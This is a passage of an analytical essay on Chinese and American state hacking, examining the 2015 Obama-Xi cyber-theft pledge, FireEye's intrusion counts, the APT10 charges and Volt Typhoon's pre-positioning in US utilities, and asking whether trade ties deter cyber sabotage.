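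The dispute became much more public in February 2013, when the American security company Mandiant attributed years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called such accusations irresponsible and unprofessional. That May the Pentagon directly accused the Chinese military of hacking American companies, and Obama prepared to raise the matter with Xi at a summit in June. But Edward Snowden's disclosures then drew attention to American surveillance. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, describes these events and quotes an editorial in China's state-run *Global Times* that accused the United States of "hypocrisy and arrogance".

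In May 2014 the US Department of Justice indicted five Chinese officers, the first time the United States had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. China warned that the charges would jeopardise cooperation between the two countries. The officers were unlikely ever to appear in an American court, and the charges did not affect Chinese exports. But they showed that American investigators could trace intrusions to named people and that the government would publish what it found.

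The economic threat followed in 2015. In April, Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and organisations involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. By August, journalists were reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had benefited from stolen secrets. On 16 September, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. He also told American business leaders that his administration was preparing measures that would significantly strain the relationship if the two countries didn't resolve the problem. Xi arrived about a week later.

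When Obama announced the deal, he still threatened sanctions against Chinese hackers who persisted, Spetalnick and Martina (2015) report in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*.

### What the pledge covers

The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) contains the full wording of the pledge. The pledge is a single sentence, and most of its phrases narrow its scope.

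Each government promises not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft. The promise covers its own officers and any hackers it hires, but not hackers it doesn't know about. FireEye describes the Chinese side as a mix of military units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and doubts that the state directs them all to the same degree. A government could therefore blame a contractor and claim ignorance. The Brookings commentary suggests that Xi might not count the army's hackers as part of the "Chinese government", though this seems far-fetched.

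The two governments renounce "cyber-enabled theft". That doesn't cover an engineer who sells blueprints to a foreign spy, or a company that buys a competitor to get its technology. The Brookings commentary predicted that China might turn to both methods, and mentioned a rumoured $23 billion Chinese bid for the American chipmaker Micron. The word "theft" also excludes an intruder who only installs a hidden way back into a network, or one who wipes a company's computers, because neither has stolen any intellectual property.

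The pledge protects "intellectual property, including trade secrets or other confidential business information", but not government secrets. Chinese hackers had stolen personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, a loss that The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* counts among the Obama administration's spectacular failures. The same theft after September 2015 would not have broken the agreement.

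The last condition, that the thief acts "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", is the hardest to apply. Suppose a Chinese intelligence service copies the design of a navigation system from an American manufacturer. The theft breaks the promise if the service wants to help a Chinese manufacturer, but not if it wants the design for the air force. The victim sees the same intrusion either way. FireEye gives navigational technology as an example of data that could serve military or economic ends, and says such cases are difficult to classify without knowing how the thief uses the data.

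Obama and Xi described the pledge slightly differently. Obama spoke of theft "for commercial advantage", while Xi, in the White House translation, promised not to engage in online theft of intellectual property and didn't mention a commercial purpose. Taken literally, Xi's promise was broader. But he had already told the *Wall Street Journal* that his government did not steal commercial secrets "in any form", so he could present the pledge as existing policy. This probably made it easier to agree, since he didn't have to admit to anything.

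The fact sheet contains three other commitments on cybersecurity: to respond to each other's requests for help in investigating malicious cyber activity, to support work on international norms, and to hold ministerial talks twice a year, with a hotline for disputes. A request for help could concern an attack that had caused damage, but neither government promised not to carry out such attacks. They "welcomed" a United Nations report on norms of state behaviour but, according to the Brookings commentary, didn't agree to implement its findings on critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

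The agreement restricts one kind of espionage and doesn't cover pre-positioning or sabotage. It has no inspections or fixed penalties. Ministers would review how well each side answered requests for help, not whether theft had stopped. A Brookings commentary predicted that private security companies would do most of the public monitoring of compliance.

### Counting intrusions

FireEye published the best-known check in June 2016. It reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It found 262 compromises, meaning cases in which a group succeeded in entering a victim's network remotely. Of these, 182 affected American organisations' networks and 80 were in 25 other countries. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients, its monitoring service and its threat-detection products.

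The monthly number of active compromises fell from 60 in February 2013 to under 10 by May 2016, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. The decline wasn't steady, since FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 intrusions for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

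| Date | Event | Active intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 | About 60 |
| April–May 2014 | The United States indicts five officers on 19 May | More than 70 in April |
| Mid-2014 | FireEye dates the start of the decline to this point | Beginning to fall |
| August–September 2015 | Reports of planned sanctions, then the pledge | Falling faster |
| December 2015–May 2016 | China reorganises its military cyber forces on 31 December | Under 10 by May |

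FireEye's chart shows *active* compromises, so it presumably includes an intrusion that lasted a year in each of those twelve months. If FireEye had counted each of its 262 compromises only in the month it began, the average over 40 months would be under seven a month. The monthly total can therefore fall because hackers break into fewer networks or because victims remove them sooner. If hackers break into five new networks every month and stay for a year in each, 60 intrusions are active at any time. If victims learn to remove them after two months, only ten are active, even though the hackers are breaking in just as often. Security got a lot of attention after 2013, so some of the decline may reflect faster removal.

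The figures for the last few months are also the least reliable, because a report from June 2016 couldn't include an intrusion that began in March 2016 and stayed hidden until 2017. Missing intrusions like this would make the final figures too low, but they're unlikely to explain a decline that began two years earlier.

FireEye's count was also broader than the two presidents' pledge, because it included successful intrusions for any purpose, while the pledge covers only theft meant to help companies. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet Saturday June 25 2016* (2016) that it was difficult to know whether intruders worked for a state and whether their motives were economic, but she said the company was no longer seeing data theft on the same scale. Analysts explained in CyberScoop's *Experts* that the count covers only intrusions with a person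 at the keyboard and that most of the data came from commercial networks.

Thirteen of the groups kept breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. One gathered data on navigational software at an American technology company. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them. FireEye saw no data leave those networks, though one of its analysts told CyberScoop that the aim was to steal intellectual property. Another group installed a hidden way back into the network of an American healthcare organisation, an act the pledge didn't forbid.

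### Why the numbers fell

The pledge can't have caused a decline that began more than a year earlier. FireEye concludes that the pledge was "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been going on for years, and suggests several causes for the decline.

One explanation is that publicly naming a military unit may have embarrassed China into restraint, or forced hackers to abandon tools that everyone could now recognise. But FireEye counted more intrusions in April 2014 than in the month of the Mandiant report, so exposure alone doesn't seem to have reduced them. It may have helped indirectly, by giving American officials the public support they needed to confront Beijing.

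The May 2014 indictment fits the start of the decline much better. It didn't threaten Chinese trade, though Beijing may have taken it as a warning that worse would follow. FireEye thinks Chinese officials probably took US measures more seriously than American sceptics expected.

The threat of sanctions came too late to explain why intrusions began to fall, but it could explain why they fell faster around the summit. FireEye suggests that China may instead have held back to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. If that were the only reason, intrusions should have risen again after he went home, but SecurityWeek reports that they stayed low until the following June. The threat therefore seems to have had some effect, though Xi's reforms could also have kept intrusions down.

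Those reforms had begun well before the agreement. Xi was prosecuting officials who used state resources for their own purposes, a group that could include military hackers who stole secrets for private clients in their spare time. In February 2014 he took charge of a new central body for internet security, and at the end of 2015 he combined the army's cyber operations into one force. A government that wanted better control of its hackers might have stopped a lot of careless commercial theft without foreign pressure.

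Intrusions should have fallen everywhere if domestic reform in China caused the decline, but mainly in the United States if American threats caused it. FireEye reports an overall decline across the United States and 25 other countries, but gives no separate trend for each. The overall decline is consistent with both explanations, because about 70% of the compromises were in the United States and a fall there alone would have lowered the total.

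Some evidence suggests that hackers moved to other targets. One group apparently stopped attacking organisations in the United States after 2014 but broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Segal cites a report by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. American pressure would explain the move, but so would China's growing concern with military rivals in its own region, at least for the attacks in Asia.

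#### Better hidden, or fewer?

The decline might also be partly an illusion, because skilled hackers leave fewer traces. Segal quotes Dave Aitel, a former official of the US National Security Agency: "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING". A smaller, better-trained force could concentrate on the most valuable secrets and avoid detection.

FireEye's analysts told CyberScoop that the remaining groups were using the same tools and methods as before the agreement. This suggests these groups hadn't become stealthier, but it can't show what happened to the groups that analysts no longer observed.

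A criminal case made public in December 2018 gives a better reason to suspect undercounting. It concerned APT10, a hacking group that had broken into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems. In the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, prosecutors say the group installed disguised software on a provider's computers and stole administrators' passwords. They say it used the passwords to enter the networks of the provider's clients, then passed the stolen files through other compromised machines before sending them out.

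To a client, such an intruder could look like its own computer contractor logging in. One successful attack on a provider could give access to dozens of companies. Prosecutors say this campaign began in 2014 or earlier, so it was probably already under way when FireEye's numbers started to fall. Commercial theft may therefore have declined much less than the count of intrusions did. But stealth probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because so many groups went quiet within two years.

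### How long did it last?

At first, other countries adopted the idea. China made a similar agreement with the United Kingdom a month later, and in November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, accepted almost the same wording. American and Chinese officials held talks in December 2015 and June 2016, and by August 2016 the hotline was working. Segal doubted that this would lead to much wider cooperation, but thought cooperation would have been nearly impossible if theft had continued at its old rate.

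Defenders of the agreement argue that it should be judged by its narrow purpose. A 2018 article in The Diplomat discusses an argument by the security scholar Herbert Lin, who drew on a recent report from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center to suggest that the agreement may have limited the kind of espionage it was meant to limit. The article adds that loudly denouncing China for all its spying could backfire if Beijing believed it had kept its word.

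By then other American officials were describing the same years very differently. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published an investigation under Section 301, a law that allows the United States to penalise unfair trade practices. According to Asia Times, the office stated that the Chinese government had supported intrusions into American commercial networks for more than a decade. In a memorandum in the Federal Register (2018), the president listed these intrusions as his fourth complaint against China and directed the Trade Representative to act on tariffs.

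The United States then put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods between July and September 2018, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Releases Updated Section 301 Report on China's Policies and Practices*. This was a far larger economic penalty than the sanctions officials had discussed in 2015, but theft apparently didn't fall. In November the USTR reported that Chinese hacking had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. In 2024 the USTR still described China as more aggressive, particularly in cyber theft. The office was defending its own tariffs in these reports, which gave it a reason to stress China's misconduct, but not to suggest that the tariffs had failed to stop it.

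Hacking was only one of the reasons for the tariffs, so they don't show that economic penalties can't deter theft. Peter Navarro, the White House adviser who helped design them, said that the estimate of harm behind them left out cyber theft. If China had stopped hacking, it would still have faced the other complaints, such as that it forced foreign companies to hand over technology, and a government has little reason to change its behaviour to avoid a penalty it expects to face anyway.

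#### The charges of December 2018

On 20 December 2018 the Department of Justice announced charges against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of the hacking group APT10. It alleged that they worked for a company in the Chinese city of Tianjin and acted with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The group allegedly carried out attacks from 2006 to 2018, and its alleged victims included a bank, a biotechnology company, car and mining companies, and more than 45 technology companies and American government agencies. No court had tried the case when the charges were announced.

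Zhu and Zhang's alleged work suggests that the agreement did not stop commercial theft, even briefly. It may have affected the army more than the civilian Ministry of State Security, since the five officers charged in 2014 were soldiers and Xi's reforms mostly concerned the military. But APT10 had been active since 2006, so the ministry did not simply take over the work after the army withdrew.

Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, said that the alleged activity violated China's commitment. Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers*, wrote only that the United States was "concerned" that it did. SecurityWeek reported that the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, also accused China of breaking its promises to the United Kingdom and the G20. The journalist Geller called the agreement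 dead.

Whether China broke the pledge depends on the purpose of the hacking, which prosecutors didn't have to prove. They charged the men with conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft, none of which requires evidence that a Chinese company received the stolen data. Rosenstein inferred the purpose from the choice of victims, many of which worked in industries that China had targeted for development in its "Made in China 2025" plan. This is reasonable evidence of a commercial purpose, since the victims included packaging businesses, whose secrets have little military use to an intelligence service. But they also included businesses working on aircraft and satellites, and in those cases China could claim a security purpose.

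China denied commercial theft throughout. In June 2016, after FireEye's report, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said that China opposed and cracked down on commercial cyber-espionage "in all forms". China's counter-accusation was hard to dismiss, since Snowden's documents had shown extensive American hacking. The United States could reply that it didn't spy to help its companies, but that might not have reassured foreign companies whose networks it had entered.

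Burke gives several possible reasons why the agreement broke down. China may never have intended to keep its promise for long, and may have agreed because the promise helped Xi's existing campaign against corruption and noisy hacking. Xi may have seen it as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Donald Trump became president. Or Chinese leaders may have counted the theft of technology with both civilian and military uses as national security. Burke points out that the Trump administration made this argument easier to make by treating economic security as part of national security.

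### What trade contributed

Trade alone didn't stop Chinese hackers from stealing from American companies. At the news conference with Xi, Obama said that American exports to China had nearly doubled since he took office and supported nearly a million American jobs (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The hackers were stealing on a large scale during those same years. If a lot of trade were enough to deter commercial theft, the theft should have been declining long before 2014.

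The risk of punishment increased. American investigators raised the chance of identifying the attacker, and the administration made it more believable that the United States would respond economically. The United States could always have threatened China's access to the American market, but this did little to deter hacking while victims stayed silent and Washington was reluctant to act.

The blowback, by contrast, was probably small, since theft leaves the victim able to operate. The thieving country might eventually lose a little if the victim went out of business, but its companies would usually gain more from the victim's market share. So the agreement is evidence about retaliation, but not about whether cross-ownership or shared losses would restrain anyone.

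The threat may have been credible partly because it was limited. The reported sanctions would have hit particular companies that profited from stolen secrets, and most trade would have continued. Suppose China would lose 100 units of income from a complete break in trade, but Beijing thinks there is only a 1% chance that the United States would accept such a break over stolen designs. The expected loss is 1. If China would lose only 5 from sanctions on a few companies, but Beijing thinks they are 60% likely, the expected loss is 3. The smaller penalty deters more because it would do the United States less harm, which makes the United States more likely to impose it.

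China also had something to gain from good relations. Xi used the visit to meet American business leaders and push for an investment treaty between the two countries. Economic ties may therefore have influenced him partly through the hope of more business, which the United States would have found harder to offer a country it barely traded with. This hope is difficult to separate from the fear of sanctions, because both gave Xi a reason to promise restraint.

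In December 2018, U.S. prosecutors identified the people they thought responsible for the hacking. The government had detailed public evidence and support from its allies, but it held off on sanctions against those who had benefited, according to ETCentric's *U.S. Charges Members of China's Elite APT10 with Hacking* (2018).

### From theft to sabotage

One could argue that if the fear of sanctions made China give up some profitable theft, it should deter sabotage even more strongly, because sabotage does visible harm and an angry public might demand a harsher response. This argument has some force if the victim is as likely to identify the attacker after sabotage as after theft, and if the attacker wants to sabotage about as much as it wants to steal.

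But commercial theft on this scale takes a long campaign, which makes it easier to trace. FireEye says attribution depends on gathering many pieces of evidence over time, such as reused tools and the hours at which hackers work. Hundreds of intrusions over several years provide a lot of that evidence. A government that sabotages one laboratory once, with a program written for the purpose, gives investigators much less to compare.

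The reported sanctions also depended on someone having profited from the theft. A Chinese manufacturer that sells a product based on a stolen design has foreign customers, bank accounts and perhaps American suppliers, so the United States can punish it without punishing everyone else. If a government secretly ruins a rival's experiment, it benefits from the rival's delay, and no company need gain anything. The victim would then have to penalise either the government directly or companies that had no part in the attack.

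China also lost fairly little by giving up commercial hacking, because it could still hack for military purposes, recruit human spies, buy foreign companies and develop its own technology. A government that wants to stop a rival from completing a dangerous project may have no such alternatives. Such a government is also most likely to consider sabotage when relations are already bad and it expects to lose trade anyway. Xi, by contrast, made his promise during a state visit intended to improve relations.

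The available figures don't show a fall in sabotage. FireEye counted network intrusions and described what it saw the intruders do, which was mostly to steal passwords, install hidden access and collect files. It didn't report that Chinese groups had often destroyed American companies' systems and then stopped. The groups may have avoided destruction because they feared losing trade, or because they wanted to copy secrets and needed the networks to keep working while they did so.

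## Has trade kept China and the United States from sabotage?

Chinese hackers have spent years inside the networks of American power, water and transport companies, and American officials believe the hackers are preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. China accuses the United States of similar preparations. In these cases, though, the accusers describe theft or access and don't say that the intruders cut off a service or destroyed a machine.

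Unused access is a better test of restraint than the commercial thefts before 2015. If hackers could have done damage for years and didn't, something may have held them back. Trade could be the reason, but there are others, and most would apply even if the two countries didn't trade at all.

### What each side could lose

The United States and China traded about $495 billion of goods and services in 2025, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026). The United States bought $308 billion of Chinese goods and sold China $106 billion of its own, and services made up the rest. In July 2026, the United States bought $15.2 billion more goods from China than it sold there, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026).

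American and Chinese companies also do a lot of business inside each other's countries, which trade figures leave out. In 2023, majority American-owned companies had sales of $475 billion in China, and majority Chinese-owned companies had sales of $153 billion in the United States. China holds $1.9 trillion of American securities, about half of it in government bonds. American investors held $510 billion of Chinese securities in May 2026.

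Direct investment, the closest of these measures to cross-ownership, is much smaller. China's direct investments in the United States were worth $19 billion in 2025, or 0.3% of all foreign direct investment there, so China owns very little of what an attack on American companies would damage. American direct investments in China were worth $120.5 billion.

Many of these ties are weakening. American imports of Chinese goods reached a record $539 billion in 2018 and were 43% lower by 2025, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Exports to China in 2025 Lowest Since 2009*. In the first half of 2026, they fell another 23% compared with the same months of 2025. But American holdings of Chinese securities grew by $150 billion in the year to May 2026, so the trend depends on which tie we measure.

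At the 2025 rate, the United States buys about $6 billion of Chinese goods a week. An attack that closed every American port for a week could delay most of those purchases, which would hurt Chinese exporters. An attack on one water company in Guam would delay almost none of them. So the harm to its own economy might deter China from attacking the whole American power grid, as Nye argues, but not from attacking a small utility.

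### Inside American utilities

The fullest official account of the intrusions is CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, published the advisory with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It concerns a hacking group that security researchers call Volt Typhoon and believe the Chinese state sponsors.

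American agencies confirmed that the group had entered the networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. The victims were in the mainland United States and elsewhere, including Guam, an American island in the western Pacific. Some networks showed signs that the hackers had kept their access for at least five years, since early 2019 or before.

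The intrusions usually followed the same pattern. The hackers studied an organisation and its staff, then got in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device. They looked for an administrator's password and used it to reach the central server, where they copied the file that holds everyone's account details and scrambled passwords. They probably unscrambled the passwords on their own machines. They then used the passwords to return and explore the network, often looking for a way from the office computers to the systems that control physical equipment.

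They mostly used tools already on the victim's computers, which made them hard to tell from ordinary staff. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours.

The agencies concluded with "high confidence" that the group was pre-positioning, partly because the hackers did so little after getting in. They stole passwords and learned how the network was laid out, but didn't take the documents a spy would normally want. They also kept returning to check that their access still worked. In one case they probably copied the password file from three servers over four years, and in another they copied it twice in nine months.

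The choice of victims also suggests preparation for sabotage rather than spying. Some were small organisations that provide critical services to larger ones or to important places. A small water company, for example, has few secrets to steal but may supply a nearby military base.

This reasoning is persuasive, although it is an inference about the hackers' purpose. In 2024, the public evidence that they could damage equipment was also weaker than the evidence that they had broken in. The agencies describe one confirmed case in which the hackers entered a control system and were in a position to enter a second. In other cases, they had passwords that would have let them reach such systems. The agencies say such access could let the hackers overheat a server room by changing its air conditioning, or disrupt energy and water controls.

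Later reports suggest that the group went further. In a 2026 briefing reposted by SoylentNews, Robert Lee, the head of the security company Dragos, said that a group Dragos considers closely linked to Volt Typhoon had broken into American electric, oil and gas companies during 2025. He said the hackers got inside the systems that manage industrial processes and took nothing useful as intellectual property. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious, but Lee's account agrees with the agencies' earlier one.

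In October 2026, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the American telecoms company Lumen, described how Volt Typhoon hides. The group sends its traffic through chains of hacked routers and other devices, which it assembles and takes apart every day. It used this network, which the researchers call Silent Train, to exploit several flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about. In several cases the hackers also erased or altered the victim's records of the intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026).

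The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that Lumen's researchers have notified hundreds of victims. Most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, and many were in Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen believes Volt Typhoon wanted to be able to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. But defence contractors have plenty of secrets, and the group also used Silent Train to copy data out of networks, so it may well be both spying and preparing for sabotage.

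#### Spying on phones and federal agencies

Salt Typhoon is a different Chinese state-backed group, and its known work is espionage. It broke into several American telecoms companies and obtained officials' text messages and phone calls, according to SC Media. Spies need a working phone network to listen to calls, so we can't credit trade with keeping the network up.

A hacking group's targets aren't enough to show whether it is preparing for sabotage. In another espionage case, the US Department of Justice seized internet domains in August 2026 from a group called QTFY, which it said had been breaking into American networks since 2018. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that the victims included the Department of Energy, the Federal Reserve and NASA, and that the group also targeted utilities. Volt Typhoon targeted utilities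 too, but officials describe its work as preparation for disruption and QTFY's as spying.

### What Chinese officials said in Geneva

In December 2024, Chinese officials met members of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva. They linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025). American officials say this was close to an admission that China was behind the intrusions.

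The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", a former American official told the *Journal*, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* says the Americans were startled because Chinese officials had previously blamed Volt Typhoon on a criminal group or accused the United States of making things up. The Americans concluded that China wanted to scare the United States away from involvement in a conflict over Taiwan, according to SecurityWeek.

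China's Foreign Ministry publicly rejected the *Journal*'s report as a "distortion of facts", according to the state-run *Global Times*. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the *Journal*, whose sources were anonymous. The American officials may also have read too much into a vague remark.

If they understood the remarks correctly, China could already use its access, without doing any damage, to suggest that American intervention over Taiwan would bring blackouts in the United States. This threat works only while China keeps the access, and an attack would prompt American companies to search their networks and remove the intruders. The reported remarks were about Taiwan, and nobody present is reported to have said that China was holding back to protect its trade.

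### China's accusations against the United States

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates and maintains China's standard time. The ministry said that in 2022 the NSA had used flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal sensitive information from staff members' phones. Fortune (2025) reports that the ministry also accused the NSA of using 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons".

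Banks use accurate time to record the order of transactions, and phone networks use it to coordinate their signals. The ministry warned that an attack could have caused communications failures, financial disruption, power cuts, transport paralysis and even failed space launches, according to Cui (2025), in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*. The ministry didn't claim that the NSA had altered the time or cut anyone's power.

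The theft from the phones was espionage, if the ministry's account is right. The rest could be espionage or preparation for sabotage. American agencies argue that a water company has little worth spying on, so hackers who stay in its network probably want to disrupt it. China could fairly make the same argument about a centre whose main job is to provide the time.

China now accuses the United States of pre-positioning. At a press conference on 27 August 2026, the day after the Justice Department's announcement about QTFY, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian about the American charges. Lin said they lacked evidence and that China opposes and combats hacking. He then accused the United States of attacking China's critical infrastructure and preparing for "large-scale destructive operations in the future", as *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) translates it. *US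 statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (Global Times, 2026), from the same newspaper, translates the phrase as "large-scale sabotage". Lin also said the United States had never responded to the accusation about the time centre.

The accusations against China have more support than those against the United States. Agencies from five countries and several private companies have described Volt Typhoon, though the five governments are allies. China's claim comes from its own security ministry. But the United States almost certainly has the skill to do what China alleges, as Stuxnet suggests, and both countries are probably preparing for a cyber conflict.

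### Why leave access unused?

Neither country is known to have used its access to do damage, and fear of losing trade is one possible reason. Either government may also fear that attacking a power or water system would lead to military retaliation by a country with nuclear weapons. Or it may be saving its access for a crisis, since an attacker can often use it only once.

Suppose an attacker's access to a victim's systems would be worth 5 if used today and 100 if used in a crisis. If a crisis has a 10% chance of coming before the victim finds the intruders, saving the access is worth 10 on average, twice as much as using it now, so the attacker holds back even if it has no trade to lose.

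Suppose that an attack today would also cost the attacker 2 in lost trade, so it is worth only 3. In a crisis, the trade is probably lost anyway. The attacker should therefore save its access if the chance of a crisis is above 3%, rather than above 5% as it would without trade. In this example, trade deters sabotage only in the narrow range between 3% and 5%. A larger expected loss would widen the range.

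The hackers may also be unable to do much damage. Getting into a utility's office network is easier than making its pumps fail, and defenders may find the intruders before they get that far. Or some sabotage may already have happened without anyone recognising it. A burnt-out transformer could be mistaken for an accident, and hackers who can alter a network's records could remove the best evidence of sabotage. Small attacks could quite possibly go unrecognised, but this is unlikely to explain the absence of large ones, since a long blackout would bring a serious investigation.

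We would expect different things to happen in each case:

| Why there is no known damage | If trade falls for good | In a crisis over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing trade | Damaging attacks become more likely | Restraint lasts while there is trade left to save |
| Fear of military escalation | No change, unless the risk of war also changes | Restraint lasts until war looks unavoidable |
| Saving access for a crisis | No change | Attacks on ports, power and communications, perhaps early on |
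| Too little ability to do damage | No change | Attacks that fail or achieve little |
| Sabotage that nobody has recognised | More unexplained failures only if trade was a restraint | More failures, some of which investigators later trace |

A Taiwan crisis would be a better test of these explanations than a fall in trade would. If China wanted to delay American ships and aircraft, disrupting ports and communications in Guam or Hawaii would be most useful before they left. China would then have little reason to wait if it had been saving its access for this purpose, but its strongest reason to wait if it had been holding back for fear of escalation, because an attack could turn the crisis into a war.

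If China attacked during such a crisis, it wouldn't show that trade had never mattered, because Beijing might by then expect to lose that trade anyway. It would be more informative if China held back during a crisis after the two countries had stopped trading, because trade could then hardly be the reason unless Beijing expected it to resume.

### Has restraint weakened as trade has fallen?

Falling trade is the only one of these tests with much evidence so far, because the United States and China haven't gone to war over Taiwan. The average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from 2.7% in 2017 to about 19% in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026). China's average tariff on American goods rose from 8% to 21%.

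Volt Typhoon was inside some American networks by early 2019, shortly after American imports from China reached a record, so heavy trade didn't prevent pre-positioning. The tariffs may have encouraged it, but the hackers could have arrived earlier, since early 2019 is only the latest date by which they got in. Preparing an attack also risks less than carrying one out, so a government that cared about trade might still prepare.

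The sharpest change came in April 2025, when the average American tariff on Chinese goods reached 164% and the average Chinese tariff on American goods reached 146%. Tariffs that high make a lot of trade unprofitable. If fear of losing trade had been the main thing keeping China from sabotage, the risk of sabotage should have been unusually high that month.

Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025) reported on 14 April that the hackers had not yet caused any disruption. Lee's account of the whole of 2025 also describes hackers who embedded themselves in utilities so they could take them down later. Neither account shows hackers moving from gaining access to causing damage as trade fell.

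This is only weak evidence against trade as the main restraint. The highest tariffs lasted only about a month before both governments cut them, and Beijing may have expected a deal all along. Even after trade fell, China would still have hundreds of billions of dollars in annual sales to lose. If the expected loss from an attack was originally ten times the benefit, it could halve and still be five times the benefit, so the government would behave the same way before and after the tariffs.

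Falling trade may also make war more likely, or at least seem more likely. A government could then worry less about losing trade and more about military retaliation, and remain just as cautious. Someone counting only attacks would see no change and might wrongly conclude that trade had never mattered.

China could also retaliate without sabotage. It matched the American tariffs, restricted exports of rare earths, delayed purchases of American aircraft and farm goods, and restricted some American companies. A government trying to change another's policy will often prefer measures like these, because the target knows who is responsible and what would end the measures. Economic ties may therefore reduce sabotage by giving governments an open way to hurt each other, as well as by giving them something to lose. But open measures can replace sabotage only when the aim is to apply pressure. Restricting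 rare earths would be a poor substitute if the aim were to delay American ships on their way to Taiwan.

Relations then improved a little, but there was no sign that the intrusions had stopped. In November 2025 the two countries extended their tariff truce for a year, and by July 2026 the average American tariff had fallen to 36.5%. Volt Typhoon had been using Silent Train for about three years when Lumen described it in October 2026, so the group was active before, during and after the worst of the tariff dispute. We don't know whether it broke into more networks when tariffs were highest. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned that Lumen's observations were not "a complete census" of the group's activity.

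The same month, Chris Butera of CISA said that hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in critical infrastructure so they could disrupt it when they chose, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*. This is almost the same warning that the agencies gave in 2024, after a large fall in trade. The hackers have checked and renewed their access over several years, which fits best with a government saving it for a crisis. It also fits with a government that fears escalation but wants the option anyway.

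Another test may come soon. In November 2026 the Trump administration proposed new maximum tariffs of 20% to 40% on 14 trading partners, including China, according to *US goods trade deficit deteriorates further* (2026). A long decline in trade with no military crisis would be a better test than the jump in tariffs in April 2025, because Beijing would have time to conclude that the trade wasn't coming back.

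#### The United States as the attacker

There is even less evidence about what restrains the United States. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the president wanted stability and wasn't looking for a "massive confrontation" with China. The Congressional Research Service takes this as a sign that deep economic ties, and China's tendency to retaliate, limit how hard the administration is willing to press. That is reasonable evidence that trade restrains open economic pressure, but we can't tell from it whether anyone in Washington has decided against sabotage for the same reason.

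#### A comparison with Russia

Comparing China with Russia suggests, but doesn't prove, that trade discourages sabotage. Dragos attributed cyberattacks on Poland's power grid in December 2025 to a group that overlaps with a unit of Russian military intelligence. By then Russia had lost most of its trade with the European Union, while China still had a lot of trade with the United States. If Dragos is right, Russia attacked a power grid when it had less trade to lose than China, which only prepared to attack one.

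But Poland was helping Ukraine fight Russia, and China and the United States weren't on opposite sides of a war like that. Poland also belongs to NATO, so attacking it risked military escalation. That risk didn't prevent the attack, which suggests that fear of escalation isn't always enough to deter sabotage either. It would be fairer to compare how China treats rivals that buy a lot from it with how it treats rivals that don't.

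## Are hidden attacks traced and punished economically?

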